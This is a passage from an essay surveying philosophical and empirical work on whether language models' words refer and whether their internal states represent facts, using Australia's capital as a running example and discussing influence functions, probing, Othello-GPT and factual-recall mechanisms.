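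Later links in the chain can lose information about the fact but can't add any. The five independent documents together hold about 0.76 bits. Storing only the majority answer loses some of that, because a vote of five to nothing is better evidence than a vote of three to two. If the documents are a model's only source of information about the fact, no training method can give it more than they contain.

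Copying does no such damage to reference, because every copy of an atlas uses "Canberra" for the same city.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Kandpal, Deng, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from about 25 percent on questions with around ten such documents to more than 55 percent on questions with around ten thousand. This was only a correlation, and well-documented facts might be easier for other reasons, so the researchers also trained a smaller model, with 4.8 billion weights, after removing the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the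 documents had caused the right answers.

Retraining a large model for every question would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a training passage had counted for more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. Passages that mentioned the first president of the United States and then George Washington influenced the completion "George Washington". When the name came first, the influence fell almost to zero. By the same pattern, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would do little to help a model complete "The capital of Australia is". A pupil could answer after reading the fact in either order, so the causal link from passage to answer depended more on word order in these models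 than it does in a person.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical reasoning question. Factual answers seem to depend more on documents that state them than mathematical ones do. However, the five million documents were only a small part of the training data, so the answers missing from them may have come from other documents.

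A document that states a fact may not be what led a model to give that fact as an answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of a whole training set of 160 billion tokens for passages that affected the predictions of a model with 8 billion weights. Its method was the best at finding these passages, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only made a type of answer or a common name more likely. For example, a list of other countries' capitals might make a model more likely to answer "Canberra". Influential passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had more training.

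OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text instead of estimating influence. It searches several trillion tokens within seconds. A match shows that the model could have got a phrase from a certain page, but not that the answer would have been different without that page.

All these methods trace answers to text. We know from ordinary history that the text depends on the fact, since people wrote "Canberra" because parliament had chosen it. Together the two links support the claim that a model's answer depends on the fact, at least for well-documented facts.

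### The argument that reference is inherited

Some philosophers think this chain is enough for a model's words to refer to things. Applied to Canberra, their argument is:

1. When people wrote "Canberra" in the training text, they referred to the city.
2. A later use of a name keeps that reference if the right kind of chain connects it to the earlier uses, whatever the user knows or believes about the city.
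3. Training creates such a chain between the text and the model's output.
4. Therefore, when the model writes "Canberra", the word refers to the city.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) defends the claim about knowledge with the example of a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing about anyone, because their marks would lack the history that connects Luke's word "Peano" to Peano.

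The usual objection to machine reference is that models receive only the forms of words, and forms don't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that forms don't determine reference but point out that the training text consists of forms with histories of use. Those histories can fix a word's reference even if the model has no access to them, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing how the name reached him.

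They are much less sure that training creates the right kind of chain, because Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. They suggest that a very light, implicit intention, like a small child's, might be enough, and leave open whether models have one. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to solve this problem while assuming that models have no mental states at all. People mostly use names automatically, and Koch argues that once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently, for example by giving the name "Napoleon" to an aardvark. A model can't make that kind of decision. An intention matters only at the moment of learning, when something must ensure that the new use continues the old one. A model's design can do this in place of an intention, because developers build models to use words as the training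 text uses them.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial because models learn from statistics about tokens, which doesn't seem to be how people learn words, and can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that a model can continue a naming practice by a different mechanism, and that people don't need to be able to recognise a thing to name it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that a model's names don't join human chains of communication, but that its output can still have meaning and be true or false.

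Koch's reply deals with Green's examples, but continuing a pattern of words isn't obviously the same as continuing to refer to something. Training rewards a correct next token whether or not the token names anything. Critics of the inheritance argument make this point in different ways.

### The octopus

The best-known objection comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict what each of them will write, and eventually poses as one of them. Bender and Koller argue that however well the octopus imitates their talk of coconuts, it doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the word with anything on land. They argue that it will be exposed when it has to respond to something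 new, such as a plea for help in fighting off a bear.

Current models can write advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument, because they have learned from vast numbers of texts about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only everyday conversation. A more important reply is that people don't have to pass the test the octopus fails. Koch imagines a woman called Martha who has heard of Barack Obama only from a conspiracy theorist. She could not pick him out of a crowd, yet she can ask who he is and whether he is still alive. If she refers to Obama, then reference doesn't require the ability to connect a name with its bearer. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, similarly argues that language models have an indirect causal connection to the world, because large bodies of text partly mirror it.

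Mandelkern and Linzen describe a human counterpart to the octopus, a man called Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that he can refer to Peano. This shows that text alone can be enough for a person to refer to something, but not that it is enough for a model. People may credit Izzy with reference because he has a human brain and wants to get out.

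Bender and Koller mainly asked whether a system could learn or understand meaning from form. The inheritance argument concerns only what the word in the octopus's message refers to, so it could hold even if the octopus understands nothing about coconuts.

### Tokens and minds

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object that the argument covers too few words. Names and terms for natural kinds, such as "water", may have histories that lead back to things in the world, but it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" leads back to. Words such as "here" and "us" can refer only if the speaker has a location and companions. This objection limits any general claim that models' words refer, but it has little effect on the Canberra example, because "Canberra" and "Australia" are names and Koch extends the argument to terms for social kinds, which might include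 "capital".

Another objection is that models don't process words. One tokeniser, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", which people don't use to refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald give a good answer in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A photocopier responds to patches of ink, not words, but its copies are still meaningful because it reliably produces words when given words. By the same standard, a system that works on fragments can pass on a whole word's history as long as it reliably reproduces the word.

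Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that only people refer, using mental structures that connect language with their models of the world. They assert that language models lack those structures. On their view, a textbook's words refer to Canberra only in the sense that writers and readers use them to refer to it. Baggio and Murphy would allow that a model's text can be *about* electrons, in that it concerns the same subject as a human text would, so people can still check whether it is true. If they are right, a causal chain could never be enough for reference, and the question becomes whether a model has internal states that play the role of those mental structures, which the history of a word can't settle.

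### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meanings only when someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita thinks a small flying mammal is stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a baseball bat, and everyone else can see this, so they assume she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. They conclude that her intention, not the most sensible interpretation of her words, determined what she said. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean different things in different languages. They suggest that people find a model's output meaningful only because they pretend that a competent speaker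 produced it.

They require only an implicit intention to assert something, which need not be conscious or articulate. A speaker has such an intention, they say, when a thought with that content explains what the speaker says. They deny that models have even implicit intentions, arguing that a tokeniser discards information about which units are meaningful, that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment, and that training teaches a model only which tokens follow which.

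The claim about vectors is true only of a word's initial vector, which attention then changes according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. "Canberra" is also the name of a British jet bomber, and a model could separate the two uses of the name in the same way. Such clusters remove one reason for thinking that a model couldn't have intentions, though they aren't intentions themselves. A system trained to predict tokens may still come to track facts, because doing so helps it predict the tokens.

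Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument also can't do much to show that models lack internal states that represent facts and explain what they write, because it partly depends on that claim. If a state that represents Canberra as Australia's capital explains why a model writes "Canberra", the model comes close to having an implicit intention by their definition.

### Libraries, copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald examine the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, its output can have only derivative meaning, passed on from the people who wrote its training text. Even an accidental copy can have this kind of meaning. If a page about Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier and the machine copied it, the name on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare.

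Unlike photocopiers, models also write sentences that nobody has written before. A program that picked words at random from books, according to how common they were, would occasionally produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think each word would have a meaning but the sentence would not, because its structure would have arisen by chance. If a program instead swapped names in existing sentences, its sentence "Plato was born in 1564" would be false but meaningful, because both its words and its structure would come from existing text. They argue that modern models work more like the second program, since models produce intelligible text when given intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on it.

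Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with English\*, an imaginary language with the same grammar as English but different meanings. If everyone had written the same training text in English\*, a model would have ended up with the same weights, so it must be sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copies in either language, and they accept that photocopies have meaning, so insensitivity to meaning can't disqualify the model. The remaining difference is that a photocopier keeps whole sentences intact and a model doesn't have to. This is a difficulty for novel sentences, but much less so for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", which people have written many times.

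New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who it said had played a critical role in the French Revolution, worked with the Committee of Public Safety and been executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him, so there was no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where human intentions might supply the reference instead.

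- *Feedback during training.* Raters may have aligned the model's words with human aims, but models without such feedback can probably perform the task too.
- *The developers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model for conversation and another build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that refer.
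- *The person who wrote the prompt.* A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the new name would still seem to refer.
- *The reader.* Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like "rain". An English speaker who heard it could learn about the next day's weather, but the frog would not have used the English word.

One can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply. If the name does refer to Robespierre, something about the model itself must connect it with him. They think the example gives some support to the idea that models have beliefs and intentions, in the undemanding sense that attributing them explains the models' behaviour well. The example also suggests a role for stored facts. The description fits Robespierre because the model had stored facts about him, and those facts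 are the only link between him and the new name.

### From words to internal states

If the inheritance argument succeeds, the words in a model's output have derived content, which they owe to the people who wrote the training text. This would not settle whether any state inside the model has original content, and Koch explicitly leaves aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The name "Canberra" in a photocopied atlas refers to the city even though the photocopier represents nothing.

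In the 2026 version of their paper, as Rhee reports, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to connect with the world. It must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to what it is about, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think the causal relation can be indirect, but they don't think relations between words are enough.

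A model plausibly meets the causal condition, because a causal chain runs from Canberra to its weights. The evidence about training documents shows that answers depend on text, and the text depends on the fact. But the condition applies to particular states, and a correct answer doesn't show which state carried the information. Rhee makes a similar objection to the inheritance argument, which explains how a word stays connected to past uses but not how a model becomes able to use that connection. In Rhee's account, training turns the relations that people's practices have left in language into numerical relations among weights and activations. Any resulting reference would be derivative and would depend on language throughout.

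### Search results and photographs

Many models can now look up facts while they answer. A search tool fetches a page and adds its text to the prompt, so the word "Canberra" reaches the activations from the page rather than from the weights. The model still uses its weights to write the query and interpret the result, but they need not store the fact. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model with a search tool could give the new answer within hours.

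Retrieving a page changes little about reference, because the page is just one more link in a chain of uses. Koch notes that a name a model picks up in conversation normally lasts only for that conversation, because most models aren't trained on users' messages. How much information the model gains depends on where the pages come from. Five search results that copy one press release provide no more information than the press release. Language models may have written some of the pages, in which case an error can pass from one model's weights to the web and then into another model's answer without anyone checking whether it is true.

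A camera records light from a city without a writer in between, so a photograph's errors are largely independent of the errors in texts. Aerial photographs of Canberra could correct a model that had learned from copied text that the city is on the coast, but they could not show that it is the capital. A photograph of Parliament House shows a large building with a flagpole, and the model learns what the building is for from a caption, which comes from the same chain of human writers as other text.

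## What a state must do to count as a representation

A representation needs the right functional role, as well as a causal origin in what it represents and information about it. A footprint in wet sand is caused by a foot and carries information about the foot's size, but nothing on the beach uses that information. If a detective works out a suspect's shoe size from the print, only the detective is using it. The causal chain from Canberra to a model's weights could similarly have left a trace that researchers can read but that makes no difference to the model's answers.

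A state must do more than play some part in a process to count as a representation. A car's drive shaft connects the engine to the wheels, but nobody thinks it represents either of them. Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, complains that cognitive scientists apply the word "representation" to almost anything that an input activates and that plays some part in the processing. Ramsey thinks this happens because many of them define cognition as the processing of representations, so they have to find representations in any model they want to count as cognitive. Ramsey's example is connectionism, the tradition of neural network research that led to language models. A network's units and weights are essential to its output, but Ramsey sees no good reason to say that they represent anything just because they pass activation along.

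Every activation that a model computes between "The capital of Australia is" and "Canberra" helps to cause the answer. If "representation" is used loosely to mean any state that helps to cause the answer, all of these activations are representations, and the claim that models represent facts is trivial. Two philosophers have proposed stricter criteria that researchers can test.

### Harding's three criteria

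Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system performing a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. At some layer, each input s produces an activation vector h(s), which the later layers turn into an output. The set of these vectors, one for each input, is a pattern of activations. It represents a property Z of the inputs if:

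1. *Information:* the pattern bears information about Z;
2. *Use:* the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. *Misrepresentation:* h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s.

Harding treats the whole pattern as the vehicle because a single vector carries no information on its own, just as a single unchanging fact has zero entropy. A vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding the set it belongs to.

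Each criterion comes with a test. For information, researchers train a probe to predict Z from the activations and measure its average loss L on new inputs. This loss is at least as large as the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows the activations, so:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

In the earlier example of a random draw from eight countries with different capitals, the initial uncertainty was 3 bits. A probe that predicts the capital with an average loss of 0.5 bits would show that the activations carry at least 2.5 bits of information about it.

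To test whether a system uses its information about Z, researchers change h(s) so that successful probes become less certain about Z, while probes for other properties make the same predictions as before. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. Harding shows why the control on other properties matters with an imagined example. The language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". When a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, BERT no longer ranks "waves" higher. But the change may also have scrambled BERT's information about sentence structure, and that could be why the ranking changed.

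To test for misrepresentation, researchers shift h(s) towards the true value of Z, again without changing anything else. If the output improves, the state was misrepresenting Z. Suppose BERT wrongly rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical.

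No experiment can try every probe or control for every other property. Harding accepts this and treats representation as a matter of degree.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether they are necessary. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

1. *Information:* R carries information about z, so that I(R;z) > 0;
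2. *Exploitability:* S can exploit that information;
3. *Behaviour:* S's exploiting it enables robust z-related behaviour;
4. *Role:* R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, meaning that it is one of the causes in the mechanism behind it.

Yetman illustrates these requirements with a map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilt milk couldn't exploit its information about the streets. Someone who can navigate with it behaves robustly, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller does nothing related to ink. This answers Ramsey's complaint, since a state must cause behaviour related to what it carries information about, not just any behaviour.

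The two accounts have nearly the same information condition, and Yetman's last two conditions require much the same thing as Harding's criterion of use. But Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that having a map should help to explain every journey across the city, not just one. Yetman's version suits stored facts better, because a memory that Canberra is the capital of Australia should help a model answer many different questions. Harding also writes about properties of inputs, such as whether a word is a noun, while Yetman's "features" include whole propositions.

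### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, because accurate representation helps to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman deliberately drops this requirement, arguing that neither explains anything by itself. A driver with a perfect map will reliably get lost if they hold the compass the wrong way round, while one whose map is accurate only for highways will do fine on the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state but can't be false. Nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't.

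The driving examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but both maps are still accurate or inaccurate. If no arrangement of streets could make a map wrong, it would only be a pattern of ink. The point about knowledge doesn't settle the matter either, because the same state can be wrong, even though it wouldn't then be knowledge. If the Australian government had secretly moved the capital last night, a pupil's memory would be in exactly the same state but would be mistaken. So Harding seems right to require the possibility of error.

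Harding's test doesn't explain what makes something an error, however, because the researcher chooses the property and supplies the correct labels. A state that makes GPT-2 prefer Chicago to Springfield as the capital of Illinois may count as a misrepresentation if the labels list capitals, and as accurate if they list biggest cities. The test can find states that cause errors by a given standard, but it can't show that the standard follows from what the state represents. This is the disjunction problem again, and Yetman's conditions don't solve it either.

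### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model can use it, because the probe may compute part of the answer itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, usually linear ones, which only compute weighted sums of the activations. Yetman argues that the later layers of a large model could extract anything that a simple probe can.

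Even a linear probe can learn the answers from its own training. Suppose a probe is trained to name the capital from a model's activations on 190 prompts, each naming a different country. The activations have thousands of dimensions and certainly record which country the prompt names, so the probe could learn the capitals one by one from the labels, even if the model had never stored them. Testing the probe on countries left out of its training would rule this out, but a probe that selects from the capitals in its training data can't output a new one. For this test, the probe would have to predict something that varies smoothly across capitals, such as latitude.

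A failed probe shows very little, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. Yetman compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. An adult can follow any clues the child can, and may succeed where the child gets stuck.

A probe may also detect the wrong property, as Marks and Tegmark warned. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using LLaMA's activations. The probes were between 72 and 97 percent accurate, but they did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some fell below chance. The probes had apparently detected a property that accompanies truth only in simple affirmative sentences.

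Interventions can show that a model uses a state, which probes can't, but they can also miss a state that the model uses. Neural networks often have redundancy, so removing a state that helps produce an answer may not change the answer, because other states can still produce it.

An intervention may have a dramatic effect and still be weak evidence that a model represents facts. Researchers raised a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value, and the model began to mention the bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks such patterns appear to meet all four conditions. If so, this pattern represents an object, not a fact. Similarly, a pattern that makes a model talk about Canberra need not represent the fact that Canberra is a capital.

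### Guarding against trivial world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a "world model" as a simplified picture of the world that a simple function can read from a network's activations. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the world produces, f₁ the part of the network that turns data into activations, and g the simple function, such as a linear probe. The network contains a world model φ(w) if:

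φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

One example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The world state w includes the reviewer's mood, α(w) is the review, and g returns the value of a single neuron. That value matches φ(w), the mood a human reader would judge the reviewer to have. The function φ must also be simple, because otherwise any function of the activations could be called a representation of the world.

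Three further conditions exclude trivial cases.

- *Learned:* no comparably simple function can read the world model directly from the input.
- *Emergent:* no such function can read it from the output.
- *Causal:* the world model determines some aspect of the output. When researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive reviews.

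Word vectors arrange countries and their capitals in a regular pattern, which researchers have often admired. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough version of this pattern. If a network's input consists of such counts, finding the pattern inside the network doesn't show that the network learned it.

Asking a model directly for the capital of Australia provides poor evidence about whether it represents the fact, because the capital fails both the "learned" and "emergent" conditions. It fails the "learned" condition because the prompt contains the word "Australia", which already determines the answer. If the input encodes each token as a 1 in a long list of zeros, a linear function can map every country to its capital. The capital fails the "emergent" condition because the model outputs "Canberra". Both failures could occur even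 if the model represented the fact.

A better question would be whether the capital of Australia is on the coast. Nobody can infer "Canberra" from the answer "no", so an intermediate state for Canberra would be emergent. To deal with the other problem, researchers could use a control that Li and colleagues suggest, which is to train the same kind of probe on a random transformation of the input. If that probe works equally well, the network's own processing has added nothing.

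### Thermostat, database and pupil

A thermostat seems to meet most of these criteria. The bend of its metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, which the thermostat uses to control the heating. If someone holds a candle near the strip, the heating stays off in a cold room, and straightening the strip would improve the result. The thermostat also works in all weather, so it seems to meet Yetman's four conditions. This is awkward for Yetman, who describes continuous feedback from the environment as a way of managing without representations. One could accept that the strip represents the temperature, or require that a state be able to stand in for something absent, as in Smith's super-sunflower when the sun is hidden. The strip fails the "learned" condition because the temperature is already the thermostat's input.

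A database row meets Harding's and Yetman's criteria too, at least when a program searches the database to answer questions. If someone changes "Canberra" to "Sydney", the program's answers get worse, and changing it back improves them. But the row's content seems to be derived, and neither set of criteria distinguishes original from derived content. So even if a language model met all the criteria, that wouldn't settle whether its content is original or derived.

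The pupil's memory has many more uses than the thermostat's strip. The pupil can use it to answer a quiz question, plan a visit to parliament or correct a friend who thinks the capital is Sydney. But the direct evidence of a representation is weaker for the pupil than for a language model, because nobody can erase one fact from a person's brain while leaving the rest intact. We credit the pupil with a representation mainly because of how the pupil behaves.

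### A table with all the right answers

Behaviour alone can't prove that a system has representations. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called a Blockhead, that talks just like his aunt Bertha by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Block used the example to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, but it works equally well for representation. A table can reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs, so a system's correct answers can't show that it isn't using one.

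Some critics describe language models as systems that memorise patterns of text and repeat them. This is implausible for conversation as a whole, because there are too many possible prompts for a model to store a response to each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of twenty tokens. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, while a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹². But a table of the world's capitals needs only about 200 entries, so the argument from size can't show that a model does more than memorise them.

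A more flexible table could match inputs approximately. Yetman describes an imaginary translation program that stores the French word *chaton* for "kitten" and also returns it for "kitty" because the two English words share pairs of letters. Yetman argues that such a program already has representations, since it compares the input with stored features. That seems right, but the features describe spelling, not cats.

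### Othello-GPT

Yetman's main evidence against the look-up view comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. A team led by Kenneth Li trained a model called Othello-GPT on millions of games, written only as lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The team gave it no information about the rules or the board. When the model continued a game, 99.99 percent of its moves were legal.

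Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. The team removed all the games that began with one of these moves, about a quarter of the game tree, and trained the model again. On test games from the whole tree, 99.98 percent of its moves were still legal. A table of memorised games would have had no entries for the missing quarter. The four openings are mirror images or rotations of one another, so the missing games resembled the others in that sense, but a table of move lists could not use this symmetry because it does not represent the board.

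The team then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or blank from the activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain how this result could mislead. If the activations merely recorded the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from those moves.

Neel Nanda and colleagues made this much less likely. The original team had needed non-linear probes, but Nanda's team found that linear ones worked if they classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move. When they changed the activations to switch a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so it was evidently using this information to choose its moves.

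Othello-GPT therefore has a good claim to represent the board. It also seems to meet Li and colleagues' conditions. Because discs change colour, the board is a complicated function of the moves, and the model outputs a move, which doesn't reveal the whole board. But the board only partly explains its play. Late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. Li and colleagues also mention evidence that the model relies on various brittle rules of thumb.

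### Why capitals are different

The test with the missing games works because Othello has rules. A model that has learned them from three quarters of the game can apply them to the rest. No rule leads from the capitals of other countries to the capital of Australia. If developers removed every mention of Australia's capital from the training text, a model could know all the other capitals and still have no way to work out "Canberra", and it would probably guess Sydney. The same is true of a person, so failing this test gives no evidence about how a model or a person stores the capitals they have learned.

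Yetman's other main example shows how much structure matters. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. When they rotated the whole set of colours, so that the codes had new names but the colours kept their relations to one another, the figure was 36 percent. When they paired codes and names at random, it was 13 percent. Countries and their capitals are much more like the random pairs.

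Othello-GPT shows that a language model can be more than a look-up table, but a model could still store arbitrary facts in one. Yetman concludes only that models don't always rely on look-up tables, and accepts that memorisation is central to both computers and brains. Goldstein and Levinstein say that memorisation is compatible with representation if a state only has to carry information, but may not be if representation requires robust models or reasoning.

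A pupil who knows a country's capital has memorised it, so memorising it can't disqualify a language model from representing that fact. For arbitrary facts like this one, we should instead look for generalisation from one question about a fact to other questions about the same fact. A system might store the fact once and use it to answer all of them, or store a separate answer to each.

### One cause behind many answers

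*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) approaches this question using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. A system has explicit knowledge if it retrieves a stored statement, as a database does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever the cause. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to one rule about ears and another about pupils, and we can't tell from its answers alone which it uses. Tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity, and has three requirements.

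1. *Semantic description:* the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. *Causal systematicity:* when several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism, the "causal common factor", produces them all.
3. *Syntactic structure:* inputs with the same meaning share some physical property that sets this mechanism going.

A Blockhead has a separate entry for each of the prompts "The capital of Australia is", "Australia's capital city is called" and "Name the Australian capital". In a causally systematic model, one mechanism produces "Canberra" for all three. The two systems give the same answers, but an intervention can distinguish them. Changing the shared mechanism to produce "Sydney" would change all three answers, while changing one of the Blockhead's entries would change only the answer to that prompt.

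This also explains why a database row seems closer to a representation than an entry in Block's table does. The row serves every query about Australia's capital, whatever its wording.

Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet the third requirement. The word "coffee" produces slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no exact property. Budding proposes that similar activations are enough, because they tend to lead to similar processing. But similarity can't be enough by itself, since "Australia" and "New Zealand" probably have similar vectors and need different answers. Budding has better evidence from editing experiments, but calls it preliminary. In these experiments, editing one fact also changed a model's answers to reworded questions and mostly left other facts unchanged.

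A common factor is common to a particular range of questions. A mechanism that handles every wording of "What is the capital of Australia?" might play no part in answering "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" Asking how many uses a stored state has is therefore more useful than asking whether a model is a look-up table. A common factor also doesn't have to stand for anything about Australia. Budding follows Davies in not requiring it to have a meaning of its own, and it could serve all these questions while tracking only a regularity in text.

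### Weights or activations

If a model represents that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the vehicle, meaning the state that carries the representation, could be its weights or its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein choose activations, which they think can refer to objects and have truth conditions. Harding also treats activations as the natural vehicle. Yetman allows for either weights or activations.

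Activations are easier to study because they change from prompt to prompt, so researchers can compare them. But they exist only while the model is running. A pupil who has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia still remembers it while asleep. If only activations can represent, however, a model represents this fact only while it processes a suitable question, and an idle model represents nothing.

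A model's weights last, but they are the same for every prompt, so they carry no information about anything when measured across prompts. They carry information about Australia's capital only when compared with the weights that training would have produced if parliament had kept Dalgety as the capital's site. It is also hard to say which weights would represent the fact because, as Budding notes, individual weights generally don't correspond to single rules, and the same weights help to process many unrelated texts.

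Martin and Deutscher's theory of remembering suggests a way to combine the two. The weights would hold the lasting trace, and the activations would be the representation the model produces from it. A probe that finds "Canberra" in the activations therefore can't show by itself that the model has stored the fact, since the name might have come from the prompt. Researchers also have to show that particular weights produce that activation when the prompt doesn't supply the answer.

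## How language models retrieve a stored fact

The word "Canberra" appears nowhere in the prompt "The capital of Australia is", so a model that answers correctly without a search tool must get the word from its weights. Researchers have traced this process by reading activations to test what information they contain, and by blocking parts of the computation or replacing one activation with another to test whether the model uses that information. Most of these studies used small or old models, and newer work has revised some of their conclusions.

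### From "Australia" to "Canberra"

The best-known account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly. Their account has three steps when applied to Canberra.

1. *Enrichment.* In the early layers, the MLPs add attributes of Australia to the vector at the token "Australia". If the subject has several tokens, as "Joe Montana" does, the attributes gather at the last one.
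2. *Relation.* The vector at the final token, "is", takes in the relation from the rest of the prompt, which here is "capital of".
3. *Extraction.* In later layers, the vector at "is" picks out the matching attribute, "Canberra", from the vector at "Australia". Attention heads do this. They are the parallel units that make up each attention part, and each can carry different information from one token to another.

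To test the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for every word. They then measured what share of the top 50 words, excluding common ones, occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "NFL" and "quarterback". When the researchers set the output of ten early MLPs to zero, the share fell by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 percent. So most of the related words came from the MLPs' weights.

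This is good evidence that the vector contains information about the subject, but the standard is easy to meet. "Sydney" appears in articles about Australia even though it isn't the capital, so a vector full of related words may not record which city is.

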